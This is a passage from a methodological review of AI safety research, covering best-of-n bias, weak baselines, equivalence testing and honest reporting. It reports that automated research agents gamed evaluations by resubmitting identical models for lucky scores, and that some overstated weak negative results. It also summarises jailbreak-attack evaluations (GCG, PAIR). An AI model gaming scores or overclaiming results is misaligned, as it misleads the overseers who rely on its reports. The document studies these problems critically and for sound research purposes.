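Chauhan assumes that psychology papers present 92% of their claims as successful. A project that repeated 100 studies confirmed about 36% of them, so the gap is 0.56. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are about 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan chose these fields because their replication records are unusually well documented, but describes all three gaps as order-of-magnitude figures.

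Despite its name, the gap reflects how well published successes hold up, not how many null results are missing. If researchers in a field published only their true successes and left a thousand failures unpublished, every published claim would hold up and the gap would be zero. The gap could still be large in a field where every result was published, if tests often produced false successes. The figures are good evidence that published success is a poor guide to real success in these fields, and missing null results are one likely reason.

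### The best of twenty variants

A false success can also arise when each test is sound. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a detector, none better than the baseline, and measures each variant's gain with a standard error of 2 points. The measured gains scatter around zero, and the team reports the highest.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of n measured gains is on average

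σ · ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where σ is the standard error, φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below z. The factor n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ is the density for one variant landing at z and the other n − 1 landing below it. For 20 variants the integral is 1.87, so the best one looks about 3.7 points better than the baseline. In the table, "significant" means more than 1.96 standard errors above zero.

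| Useless variants tried | Average measured gain of the best | Chance that at least one looks significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 12% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 40% |
| 50 | 4.5 points | 72% |
| 150 | 5.3 points | 98% |

The effect is smaller when the errors are correlated. If the team measures the baseline only once, with as much noise as each variant, an unlucky baseline score makes all 20 variants look better by the same amount. The best variant then looks about 2.6 points better on average.

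A held-out test removes this bias. The team picks the winner on one set of cases, then measures it once on a fresh set. Luck on the first set has no effect on the second, so a useless winner shows no gain there on average, whether the team tried 20 variants or 2,000. The new measurement still has its own standard error, but the chance that a useless winner looks significantly better is back to 2.5%.

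Trying many variants is still worthwhile if some of them are really better. Suppose the true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation. The top-scoring variant of 20 will then show a gain of 5.3 points on average, but its true gain will average about 2.6 points, which is what a held-out test would show. The held-out score stays unbiased only if it doesn't influence the choice of variant. If the team tests five finalists on the held-out set and reports the best score, that score will again tend to overstate the gain.

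This also explains part of the harm from tuning a baseline less than the mechanism. A team that tries 20 settings of its mechanism and one of the baseline has 20 chances of a lucky result for the mechanism and only one for the baseline. A held-out test removes the luck but doesn't make the comparison even, because the team may also have found a better setting for the mechanism while leaving the baseline with a poor one. In AI safety, the evidence for this cause comes from individual cases, such as the comparison of SAE probes with ordinary ones.

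### Noisy tests

Many safety tests have a larger standard error than the 2 points in the example. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the collections commonly used to test whether models resist jailbreaks contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

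Small choices in the set-up can also change the results. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request, against the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They varied details such as the formatting of the conversation, the characters the attack could use and the numerical precision of the model. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, and fell to 47% without a system message. When they compared two automatic judges of harmful answers on more than five million outputs, the judges' results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks.

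Noise alone is as likely to worsen a mechanism's measured results as to improve them. It favours the mechanism when researchers can choose what to report, or when they check disappointing scores for mistakes in the set-up more carefully than pleasing ones. If a team measured an undefended model with the set-up that gave 85% and a defended one with the set-up that gave 71%, a defence that did nothing would appear to cut the attack success rate by 14 percentage points.

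Judges' mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless answers harmful. An attack that gets 100 independent attempts at one prompt will then have a 63% chance of appearing to succeed at least once, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to allow for the judge's error rate when an attack gets many attempts.

They also give reasons for using small tests. Attacks can require hundreds of thousands of model runs per prompt, and a small test is enough to detect a large effect. In one study they cite, 100 carefully chosen questions gave a reliable estimate of scores on a benchmark of more than 15,000. Their evidence that safety tests are noisy is strong, but they don't measure how often the noise leads researchers to drop an unfavourable comparison.

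### A count of weak baselines in fluid dynamics

Researchers have carefully counted weak baselines in a field far from AI safety. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how fluids flow, and they solve them approximately with standard numerical programs. Many researchers have trained neural networks to do this faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of such a network with a standard program. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the network was faster and 4 that it was slower.

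They checked the 76 winning papers against two rules. The two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because anyone can speed up a standard program by accepting a rougher answer. The standard program must also be efficient for that equation. Sixty papers (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 passed both and 2 were doubtful.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the baseline did better. One network that had appeared up to 1,000 times faster was ten times slower than the stronger baseline. They mostly picked highly cited papers, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. They also judged fairness themselves, though when they were unsure whether a paper met a rule, they counted it as meeting it.

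Their evidence on unreported comparisons is harder to interpret. They took 60 papers on a type of network that, they argue, its users know to be slower than standard programs. Only 8% of these papers compared speed in the abstract, against 80% of the 76 winners. But a paper could count as a winner only if it compared speed somewhere, and the 60 papers did not have to meet that requirement. Seven of the 60 compared speed at all, five of them in the abstract, which is close to the winners' rate. The stronger evidence is that the other 53 left out a comparison that their authors would have expected to lose.

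Some weak baselines are honest mistakes. McGreivy and Hakim point out that choosing an efficient program takes expertise that many machine-learning researchers lack, and that even specialists find it hard to predict which program will be fastest. But three of the papers reported a stronger baseline in the main text or appendix and gave only the result against a weaker one in the abstract, which ignorance can't explain.

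Failing to think of a trivial baseline is even harder to measure, because it leaves no trace in the paper. A budget-matched random gate is easy to run, but only if someone realizes that a gate might help merely by admitting less. The evidence that such oversights are often honest is anecdotal, such as researchers correcting themselves in public, as Bacellar did.

### No comparable count for AI safety

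Nobody appears to have counted how many AI safety papers omit a simple baseline, use a weak one or leave out a negative result. The nearest figures come from a pilot study of ten alignment papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). One paper met the criterion for complete reporting (10%, with an interval from 2% to 40%). None of the ten cited an independent check of its central claim, such as a replication or an outside audit.

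In a separate audit by Navaie of eight influential papers, all eight scored zero out of two on a criterion for reporting failures and null results, conflicts of interest, and corrections. Navaie chose the papers for breadth, not at random, and scored most of them alone. The standard is also demanding, since full marks require researchers to specify their main outcomes in advance or justify choosing them later. A larger study with two scorers per paper is under way, but it isn't designed to judge whether baselines are strong.

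Larger surveys have measured other things. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers and found that 93.8% rely on automated metrics. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined how 210 benchmarks specify risks, choose metrics and deal with validity.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) reviews more than 2,000 reports on gates and other ways of dividing work between models. To look for selective reporting, it counts the reports that give a result for quality but not for compute use or speed, and the reverse. A similar survey of safety gates could count papers that report the harmful actions a gate blocks but not the harmless ones it blocks.

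### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now carry out some safety research, and they can try far more variants than people can. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small models. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten problems, such as deception or sycophancy, for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, saw how the methods scored on several benchmarks and tried again, producing between 44 and 221 methods per problem.

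Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of so many scores is biased upwards. They therefore tested the top method for each problem on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, and the method beat the untrained model in all ten cases. They also used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the ones they chose. They tested those with the auditing program Petri, which they had not used to make the choice, and the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem and length of conversation.

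Chen and colleagues plotted the score of every method, including the failures, so readers can see how many attempts it took to find each winning method. The agents also had to describe each method before they saw its score, which stopped them from inventing a rationale afterwards.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of the agents with human researchers is less even. Twenty-eight people with safety experience had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but couldn't revise it after seeing a score. On jailbreaks, the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap to a perfect score and the best human idea closed 10%. Luck among about 150 scores is unlikely to explain the 57-point difference, but the agents' repeated feedback might, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

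A monitoring system confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, deliberately exploiting the best-of-20 effect. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported method.

Agents with a more open-ended task behaved differently. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Those papers' authors then reviewed the results. Beforehand, 7 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results or p-hack (try different analyses until one looks significant).

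Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence of this in the logs. The agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. After an automatic reviewer demanded stronger experiments, one agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own method, and the comparison overturned the agent's headline claim.

The agents made the opposite mistake and overstated weak negative results. One tried a few ways of using a model's internals to detect that its data had changed, found none that worked, and argued that no such detector could exist. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". The task required a paper and didn't let the agents give up, so a negative result was a convenient way to finish. Some collaborators thought settling on one so early was close to cheating. Both human reviewers rejected the papers.

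The agents' goals may explain the contrast, since Anthropic's agents were trying to raise a score and these agents were trying to satisfy reviewers. But the second study covers only two questions, and the projects differ in many other ways.

Chauhan describes a slower risk, which is that AI systems may keep proposing ideas that people have already tried without success, because the literature they learn from contains few failures. Chauhan suggests that an automated research system could amplify this distortion in the literature 2.18 times. That number is the product of three assumed factors (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), and nobody has measured it in a working system.

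### Reasons to leave results out

Many null results have little value. Most new ideas fail, and a failure is uninformative if few people would have tried the idea or if the test was too small to detect a useful gain. Space and readers' time are also limited. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, limits papers to nine pages, and one human reviewer complained that it was "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important" in an agent's paper.

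These are good reasons not to write up every failed project, but they hardly apply to a failed comparison inside a published paper. Readers of a paper that recommends a gate need to know how a random gate performed, and reporting that takes one row of a table.

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. For example, a list of harmful requests that a detector misses would help attackers. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post about unpublished work at AI companies, also mentions findings that could make other companies' models more capable and early results that might cause a false alarm. It suggests that a company might also withhold findings for commercial reasons, to keep safety as a selling point, avoid bad publicity, or hide a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use.

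The post is partly speculative, and it cites conflicting staff accounts. One OpenAI researcher wrote that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, while a former employee described pushback against publishing work that drew attention to such risks. The post also cites a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind delays "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. According to the post, lack of time and the modest novelty of much of the work probably explain most unpublished safety research.

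A company can often publish the comparison even when the details are dangerous. It could report that its detector caught no more harmful requests than a keyword list did, and leave out the requests themselves. Navaie's proposed rules would allow this. Attackers would still learn that the detector is weak, so the company might reasonably replace it before publishing.

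## What makes a baseline fair

A detector may beat a keyword list because it is better at spotting harmful requests, or because its developers spent a month on the detector and ten minutes on the list. To tell which, readers need to know what the researchers kept equal. The table covers ten comparisons, two from each of the five groups of cases.

| Mechanism | Baseline | Matched on | Where the mechanism won | Where it didn't |
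|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on evidence cards (Zhang and colleagues) | Random gate | Number of cards in each case | Glaucoma, by 9.3 points | No losses, but only 1 point ahead on medical questions |
| Handover to a stronger model (LEASH) | Random handover | Share of tasks handed over | All four small models, by 6.6 to 11.9 points | No losses, but a second component supplied part of the lead |
| Written procedure (Johnson and Naimi) | No procedure | Model and tasks | Prior authorization, with three models | Most other combinations of model and task |
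| Fixed checks before tool calls (Reddy and colleagues) | No checks | Tasks, agent and simulated customer | Airline tasks, by 12.4 points | Retail tasks |
| SAE probes (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Five ordinary methods | Data, layer and selection rule | A minority of datasets | Average over 113 datasets |
| SAE steering (AxBench) | Prompting | Concepts and instructions | Neither model | Both models |
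| Trained SAE (Korznikov and colleagues) | SAEs with random parts | Training data, size and settings | Explained variance, in all 30 comparisons | Editing, against the soft-frozen decoder |
| Steering vector against sycophancy (Luo and colleagues) | Random directions | Side effects on unrelated prompts | Average effect, against two of three families | Average effect against sign-shuffled directions, and worst items against all three families |
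| White-box auditing tools (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Chat alone | Agent and its token limit | Document-trained models with weaker training against confession | Both groups with stronger training |
| Gradient tools (Pando) | The model's own explanation | Ten examples | When the explanation was missing or false | When the explanation was true |

In every row, the baseline differs from the mechanism in some way that wasn't matched. For example, the random gate in the first row admits as many cards as the real one, but the real one also needs an extra model run to read them. Such a mismatch matters if it could explain the result. Five kinds of mismatch recur in these cases, and each suggests a criterion for a fair comparison.

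### Five criteria

Two methods have an equal budget if both get the same amount of anything that improves results without skill. For a gate this is usually the number of interventions, for an attack on a model it is computing power or attempts, and for a steering vector it is side effects. *When and What to Teach* (2026) meets this criterion. Its gate decides which of a web agent's failures are worth a query to a teacher, and a random gate gets the same number of queries. With 85 queries each, the paper's gate found 35 failures that the teacher could help with, and the random gate averaged 31.1. The comparison is fair but inconclusive, because the standard deviation of a random draw of 85 could be as high as 4.4, so the lead of 3.9 may be luck.

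Johnson and Naimi's headline result, 84% on prior authorization, may not reflect an equal budget, because it came from choosing among five attempts. With one attempt, the case-specific instructions scored 68%, so the extra attempts account for 16 points of the 44-point lead over the general procedure. It would also have been fair to give the general procedure five attempts and the same method of choosing among them.

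Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either a fixed budget or a fixed success rate. Otherwise, nobody can rank two attacks when one succeeds more often but needs a larger budget. They point out that researchers usually run the GCG attack with its default settings, which use a very large number of steps. This makes GCG look inefficient beside newer attacks, although it can do well with far fewer steps.

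Equal information means both methods see the same inputs, labels and parts of the model, unless the researchers want to test the effect of a difference in one of these. Zhang and colleagues compared their system with four agent systems built on the same language model and gave every system the same cards. Their system was significantly more accurate in 19 of 20 comparisons, and better tools can't explain this result. AuditBench is harder to judge because the agent could choose a theme for the prompts that the best tools ran, but not for the prompts used to produce the SAE features.

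If a mechanism and its baseline can't have the same information, researchers can measure how much the extra information affects the result. In the glaucoma test, the Checker's selection term, which measures its advantage over random cards, fell from 0.152 to 0.105 when it saw only the cards and not the original scan. It kept about 70% of its advantage, though the cards still show the scan with an outline drawn on it.

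Equal tuning means researchers work as hard on the baseline as on the mechanism. Identical settings don't ensure this, since a setting that suits one method may not suit the other. Kantamneni and colleagues met the criterion by using the same validation data to choose among SAE probes and ordinary ones.

Johnson and Naimi's test of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash is more doubtful. The model passed 3 of 25 tasks without help and 5 with their instructions. An automatic loop then revised the instructions twice based on the failures, and the model passed 8 of the same 25 tasks. The unassisted baseline got no such revisions. Johnson and Naimi acknowledge that new tasks would be a stronger test.

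Tuning also includes checking that the baseline works. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling an invisible whitespace character could lower the GCG attack's success rate against a Llama 2 model by 28%. A researcher who tested a defence with that faulty attack would overestimate how well the defence works.

Both methods should also be tested on the same cases, including some that differ from the training data. Google DeepMind's comparison of SAE and linear probes did this, using jailbreaks that were not in either kind of probe's training data. The care-management results from Johnson and Naimi don't meet this criterion. Opus 4.8 scored 56% with the general procedure and 40% with the case-specific instructions, but the two versions were tested with different simulated patients because the company behind the model that played the patients had retired it. The score for Opus without any procedure,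 also 40%, came from a public leaderboard instead of Johnson and Naimi's own runs. They disclose both problems.

A defence can also do well because its developers trained it on the kind of attack used to test it. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, which trains a model to resist GCG. The trained model also holds up fairly well against other attacks that try to force the same opening words from it, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request.

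Researchers should use the same rule to choose which version of each method to report. Reddy and colleagues' headline result is 42.0% from a set of four checks, although a set of six scored 46.0%. They chose the four checks using gpt-4o-mini, then tested them unchanged on the stronger gpt-5.2, where success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% (the interval for the gain was 0.4 to 20.8 points). The choice of checks can't have exploited lucky runs on gpt-5.2, although the tasks were the same.

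By contrast, an overview table by Johnson and Naimi reports, for some models, the best result from several kinds of added instructions. It lists 28% for Claude Fable 5, which came from a lighter version of the procedure. The full procedure scored 16%, and the model alone scored 20%. A note explains the choice, but anyone who compares 28% with 20% is comparing the best of several versions with a single baseline.

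### Current practice or a control

Researchers disagree about which baseline matters most. One view is that a mechanism must beat what a competent practitioner would do today. A company that wants to detect harmful requests can already use a prompt or a linear probe, so it has no use for an SAE that detects fewer of them.

The other view is that a new method should first be compared with a control that isolates its central idea. Researchers have had years to improve the established methods, and a new one may lose to them because its details are still crude. A control can also expose problems that a comparison with current practice would miss. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained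 on ordinary models. High scores therefore don't show that an SAE has found something the model learned, a problem that comparing SAEs with prompts could not have revealed.

These baselines test different things, and a mechanism can succeed against one and fail against the other. In Pando, when the model explained itself truthfully, the best gradient tool still improved on the ten examples alone. Asking the model worked better, so an auditor in that position had no reason to use the tool, even though the idea behind it was sound. The gate that passed claims from Jev to GPT-6 Astra saved money without a visible loss of accuracy, but so did random escalation. That result could satisfy a buyer, but it doesn't show whether Jev's confidence identifies the hard claims.

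A published rival can't replace either baseline, because the rival may do worse than chance. In a statistical analysis by He and colleagues, their gate beat a rival gate by 25.2 percentage points when each allowed 60% of the runs, but beat a random gate by only 18.8 points.

Current practice isn't always obvious, either. For the airline agent, it could be a forceful prompt that states the rules, which wasn't tested, or a stronger model. Without any checks, gpt-5.2 succeeded in 61.2% of runs, while gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 42.0% with them. A developer who can afford the stronger model would gain more by switching to it than by adding the checks to gpt-4o-mini, though the checks seem to help gpt-5.2 too.

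A paper can include both comparisons by adding a row to its results for the control and another for current practice. The control matters most if the paper claims to explain why a mechanism works. If the paper recommends the mechanism for use, it must compare it with current practice.

### Baselines that are too strong

Some baselines have an unfair advantage over the mechanism. The system tested by Zhang and colleagues scored 83.7% on chest X-rays, not significantly different from the 82.2% scored by Hulu-Med-14B, a medical model with nearly twice as many parameters. But Hulu-Med's training data include chest X-rays, possibly from the same source as the test images. If so, training on similar images may have raised its score, and the near-tie understates what the smaller system achieved.

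A random control can be stronger if it contains information about the model. Korznikov and colleagues tried two kinds of random direction for their frozen decoder. The first was equally likely to point anywhere, while the second followed the pattern in which the model's real activations vary, so it contained some of this information. The second kind raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 and single-feature probing accuracy from 0.67 to 0.69, and the main results use it. The trained SAE had only one kind of starting point. A control with the first kind would have been a cleaner test of what an SAE learns, while the second shows how well a decoder can do with the model's broad statistics and no learned directions.

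A fixed part of the test can also favour the baseline. The choice of layer, for example, may have favoured ordinary probes over SAE probes. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that an automatic judge wrongly flagged more answers as harmful from models with a defence called circuit breakers than from the baseline models, which made the defence look worse than it was. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check the judge by hand, for example on 100 answers.

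Sometimes the baseline leaves nothing to gain. The limit is

largest possible gain = share of cases the baseline fails × share of those failures the mechanism could prevent

On the airline tasks, gpt-4o-mini failed in 70.4% of runs without checks. About 78% of the failures in the study were the silent kind that the checks target, so perfect checks could have gained at most 55 points. The actual checks gained 12.4 points. On BFCL, another benchmark of tool use, Reddy and colleagues tried a different check that never fired in 200 tasks, so it could not have changed the score. The score still moved from 52.5% to 51.0%, which must be noise, and it would be a mistake to count this result as a failure of the check.

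Reddy and colleagues list five conditions that a benchmark must meet to test such checks:

- The agent's actions have a structured form that code can read.
- The tools carry out forbidden requests without an error.
- Code can decide from the current records whether a rule applies.
- The benchmark scores the final state of the records.
- The tasks lead agents to break the rules.

They looked for a second benchmark that met all five requirements and found none. WorkBench came closest, but its tasks rarely led agents to break a rule, and only one of five checks fired in a trial. Requiring room for improvement can also lead researchers to pick only the tasks with the most forbidden actions, which exaggerates the gain, as it did in the airline study. Researchers should therefore confirm that a benchmark has room for improvement, then report the result on the whole benchmark.

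### When a tie is good enough

A mechanism that only matches its baseline may still be worth having if it offers a guarantee, costs less, makes decisions that people can inspect, or makes mistakes on different cases. Each of these advantages needs its own evidence.

A fixed check can guarantee that an agent never carries out a particular forbidden action, which a prompt can't do. To establish that guarantee, developers have to show that the code expresses the rule correctly and that every route to the action passes through the check, even when something breaks. The checks in the airline study don't meet the last condition, because Reddy and colleagues designed them to let a call through if the check crashes. This prevents a bug from blocking legitimate work, but the guarantee holds only while the check runs properly. A success rate isn't evidence of the guarantee either. The cancellation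 check's record of 161 correct blocks shows that it rarely blocks the wrong thing, but not whether any forbidden cancellations got through.

For a claim of lower cost, researchers have to show that the cheaper mechanism is not meaningfully worse, and a non-significant difference isn't enough. Suppose they will accept a loss of up to m, and exactly one of the two methods is right on a share d of cases. If the methods are in fact equally good, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of showing this, with a one-sided 5% test, is about

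n ≈ 6.2 × d / m²

With d at 10% and m at 2 percentage points, this is about 1,550 cases. Many safety tests are much smaller.

The saving also depends on whether researchers measure tokens or time. On glaucoma, the system from Zhang and colleagues used about 25,300 tokens per case, while MDAgents, a rival system, used 164,600. On medical questions, it used less than half as many tokens as another rival, MedAgents, but its median time was slightly longer, at 39.0 seconds against 37.9. A hospital that pays by the token would therefore save money on those questions, even though its doctors would typically wait slightly longer for an answer.

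An inspectable decision is valuable if it helps people find and correct mistakes. The best evidence would come from showing reviewers both right and wrong decisions, some with the mechanism's explanation and some with whatever the baseline provides, then counting how many mistakes they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. An automatic interpretability score can't replace this experiment, since SAEs trained on random models often score well too. Readable code helps more directly, because a developer could read the faulty airline baggage rule and correct it once the audit had exposed it.

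The last reason to keep a mechanism is that it may fail on different cases from the baseline, so using both would catch more. A fair test compares using both with using the baseline twice. AuditBench allows a rough estimate, since Petri's transcripts raised success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for deference to mistaken users and lowered it from 60 to 37 for animal protection.

If runs are independent and the models with each behaviour are equally hard to audit, two chat runs would find the deference 46% of the time, while a mixed pair, with one run of each kind, would find it 74% of the time. For animal protection, two chat runs would succeed more than 99% of the time and the mixed pair 97%. The mixed pair gains 28 points on one behaviour and loses 2 on the other, even though Petri's transcripts lowered the overall success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours because they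 contrast, so the average gain over all 14 is probably smaller. To measure it, researchers would need to score the pairs of runs on every model.

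## How to report partial success

Suppose a gate scores 42% and its baseline 40%, with 200 independent trials each. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −7.6 to +11.6 points, so the gate could be clearly worse than the baseline, about equal to it or much better. A paper that reports either "an improvement of 2 points" or "no difference" claims something the data don't establish.

### Showing that two methods are equal

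An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption of no difference. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule it out. It has four steps:

1. Before the test, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. Here it is 3 points.
2. They test whether the data rule out that the gate is 3 or more points worse.
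3. They test whether the data rule out that the gate is 3 or more points better.
4. If both p-values are below 0.05, they conclude that the gate and the baseline are equal within 3 points.

In the example, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points. The measured gain of 2 points is 5 points above the lower limit of −3, or 1.02 standard errors, which gives p = 0.15. It is 1 point below the upper limit of +3, which gives p = 0.42. The data therefore can't rule out a true difference below −3 or one above +3. Checking whether the 90% interval fits inside the margin gives the same answer more quickly. Here the interval runs from −6.1 to +10.1 points, well beyond the margin on both sides.

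The researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because a wide enough margin makes almost any result look like equality. A team that had already seen this interval could pass the test by picking a margin of 11 points.

If both methods really succeed on a share p of cases and the margin is m, the number of trials each method needs for an 80% chance of passing is about

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

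The 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold in each test, and the 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failing each one. If p is 41% and m is 3 points, n is about 4,600 trials, or 23 times the number in the example. Other goals need different numbers.

| Goal, with an 80% chance of reaching it | Size of test |
|---|---|
| Show equality within 3 points when the methods really are equal | 4,600 trials per method |
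| Show equality within 3 points when the gate is really 2 points better | 30,000 trials per method |
| Show that a real gain of 2 points is more than zero | 9,500 trials per method |
| Show equality within 3 points on shared cases, when exactly one method succeeds on 10% of them | 950 cases, each run with both methods |

The last row shows the benefit of pairing, which means running both methods on the same cases. Only cases where exactly one method succeeds then contribute to the difference between the methods, so their share, d, replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. If the two methods' results were unrelated, d would be about 48% and pairing would not reduce the number of runs. If d is 10%, the test needs 950 cases, or 1,900 runs in total instead of 9,200.

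Pairing would have helped in the original example too. Suppose the gate and the baseline had run on the same 200 cases, with only the gate succeeding on 12 and only the baseline succeeding on 8. The 95% interval for the difference would have been −2.4 to +6.4 points, which is less than half as wide as the original interval but still inconclusive. Pairing helps less with agents, because the same agent may succeed on a task once and fail the next time.

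### A study that tested for equality

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used an equivalence test on a large scale. A scaffold is a program that wraps a model and calls it several times to complete a task. Most safety benchmarks test models without one, so Gringras asked whether the scores still hold once a model is inside a scaffold. The study covered six models and four benchmarks, for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

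- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator.
- The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic, a second call to the same model that reviews the answer for unsafe, biased or false content.
- Map-reduce splits the question into parts, has separate calls answer them, and combines the answers.

The critic scaffold is in effect a safety mechanism, and its do-nothing baseline is the model answering directly, without a scaffold. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Without a scaffold, 75.9% of answers were safe. That share fell by 0.8 percentage points with ReAct, 0.8 with the critic and 7.3 with map-reduce.

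Both 0.8-point falls were statistically significant, but also equivalent to no change within the 2-point margin Gringras had set beforehand. For ReAct, the 90% interval ran from −1.2 to −0.3, which excludes zero but lies well inside the margin. The two findings are compatible because a real effect can be too small to matter.

However, methods that score equally on average can still differ in individual settings. The critic raised the truthfulness score by 4.1 points, but on bias questions where the text contained the answer, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with it and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

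When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question, the separate calls usually didn't include the answer options, so the fall with map-reduce doesn't simply mean that models became less safe. In a follow-up on two benchmarks, Gringras put the options back, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for the fifth.

### Showing how far a conclusion depends on the analysis

Researchers who analyse such data have to decide which benchmarks and models to include and whether an unreadable answer counts as unsafe. They could try several combinations and report only the most attractive result. To guard against this, Gringras used a specification curve, which repeats the analysis for every combination of a list of choices and shows all the results. The main curve varied three choices, giving 18 analyses, and an exploratory one varied nine, giving 384.

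The effect of map-reduce was statistically significant in all 18 analyses on the main curve. The critic's effect was much less stable. It slightly reduced safety in the main result, but 74.2% of the 384 exploratory analyses showed a significant improvement. A researcher who ran only one of those could have reported in good faith that a critic makes models safer.

The exploratory curve shows that the direction of the critic's effect depends on decisions that readers of an ordinary paper would never see. The 74.2% isn't the probability that the critic helps, because all 384 analyses reuse the same answers, some of the choices are easier to defend than others, and the curve covers five models instead of six. Gringras's registered plan also called for more analyses, between 1,000 and 2,000.

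Gringras used a language model to judge refusals. Keyword matching, a common alternative, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

### Seven reporting practices

The first practice is to state the claim and its conditions together in the abstract, so that readers don't apply the result where nobody tested it. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, asks authors to give caveats as much prominence as their seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. The conditions include the models, the tasks, the baseline and even the form of the questions. When Gringras gave five models the same sycophancy questions in two forms, 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended answers were non-sycophantic. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended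 ones.

Reporting results for every setting reveals losses that an average can hide, as the average for white-box tools in AuditBench would have. Comparing the mechanism with trivial baselines keeps a gate from looking effective just because it intervenes often. One table can show both, with a row for each setting and columns for the mechanism and each baseline.

Preregistration means writing down hypotheses, measures and pass criteria before seeing the results. It keeps researchers from presenting a surprise as something they expected, provided they also report how each prediction turned out. Gringras registered four predictions about particular benchmarks and counts one as confirmed, the prediction that the critic would reduce sycophancy. The prediction that scaffolds would leave truthfulness unchanged failed badly, since map-reduce lowered the truthfulness score from 83.5% to 64.2%. Rosenthal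 scored his predictions for the distillation column in the same way, and Luo and colleagues fixed their pass criteria for steering vectors in advance.

Keeping failed runs matters because a mechanism can cause the failures. With ReAct, 3.4% of one model's multiple-choice answers were unreadable, compared with 1.0% without a scaffold. ReAct lowered that model's score by 1.6 points if those answers count as wrong, but raised it by 0.6 points if the researcher drops them. Some exclusions are still necessary. Gringras removed 2,696 answers and explained why; the wrong model had produced 2,000 of them. Researchers should also keep the raw outputs. Gringras read them and found that a bug in the answer-extraction program had created a false gap of 48 points.

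Researchers need to label comparisons they add later, because data that suggested an idea can't independently test it. After registering the study, Gringras realised that the questions meant to measure sycophancy tested factual knowledge instead. Gringras introduced new questions in an addendum to the plan and kept the old ones as a control. A table in the paper lists nine points where the study departed from the plan or at first seemed to, including a configuration error that gave scaffolded models half the planned output length.

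The last practice is to state the smallest effect the test could reliably detect, so that readers don't take a non-significant result as proof of no effect. An ordinary test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. For the gate that scored 42%, that is nearly 14 points. Gringras calculated a figure of about 5.8 points for one model with one scaffold on a benchmark of 500 questions. Such a comparison could therefore easily miss a fall of 3 or 4 points.

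### Rewriting an abstract

The following abstract describes an invented gate called SafeStep. Every number in the first version is correct.

| Overclaiming version | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| SafeStep is a gate that reliably stops AI agents from causing harm. | SafeStep is a gate that blocks an agent's action when a language model judges it harmful. We tested it with one agent on three kinds of task, with 200 runs per condition. |
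| It raises safe task completion from 38% to 61%. | On command-line tasks, the agent completed 61% of runs safely, compared with 44% under a random gate that blocked as many actions and 38% with no gate. The lead over the random gate is 17 points (95% interval 7 to 27). |
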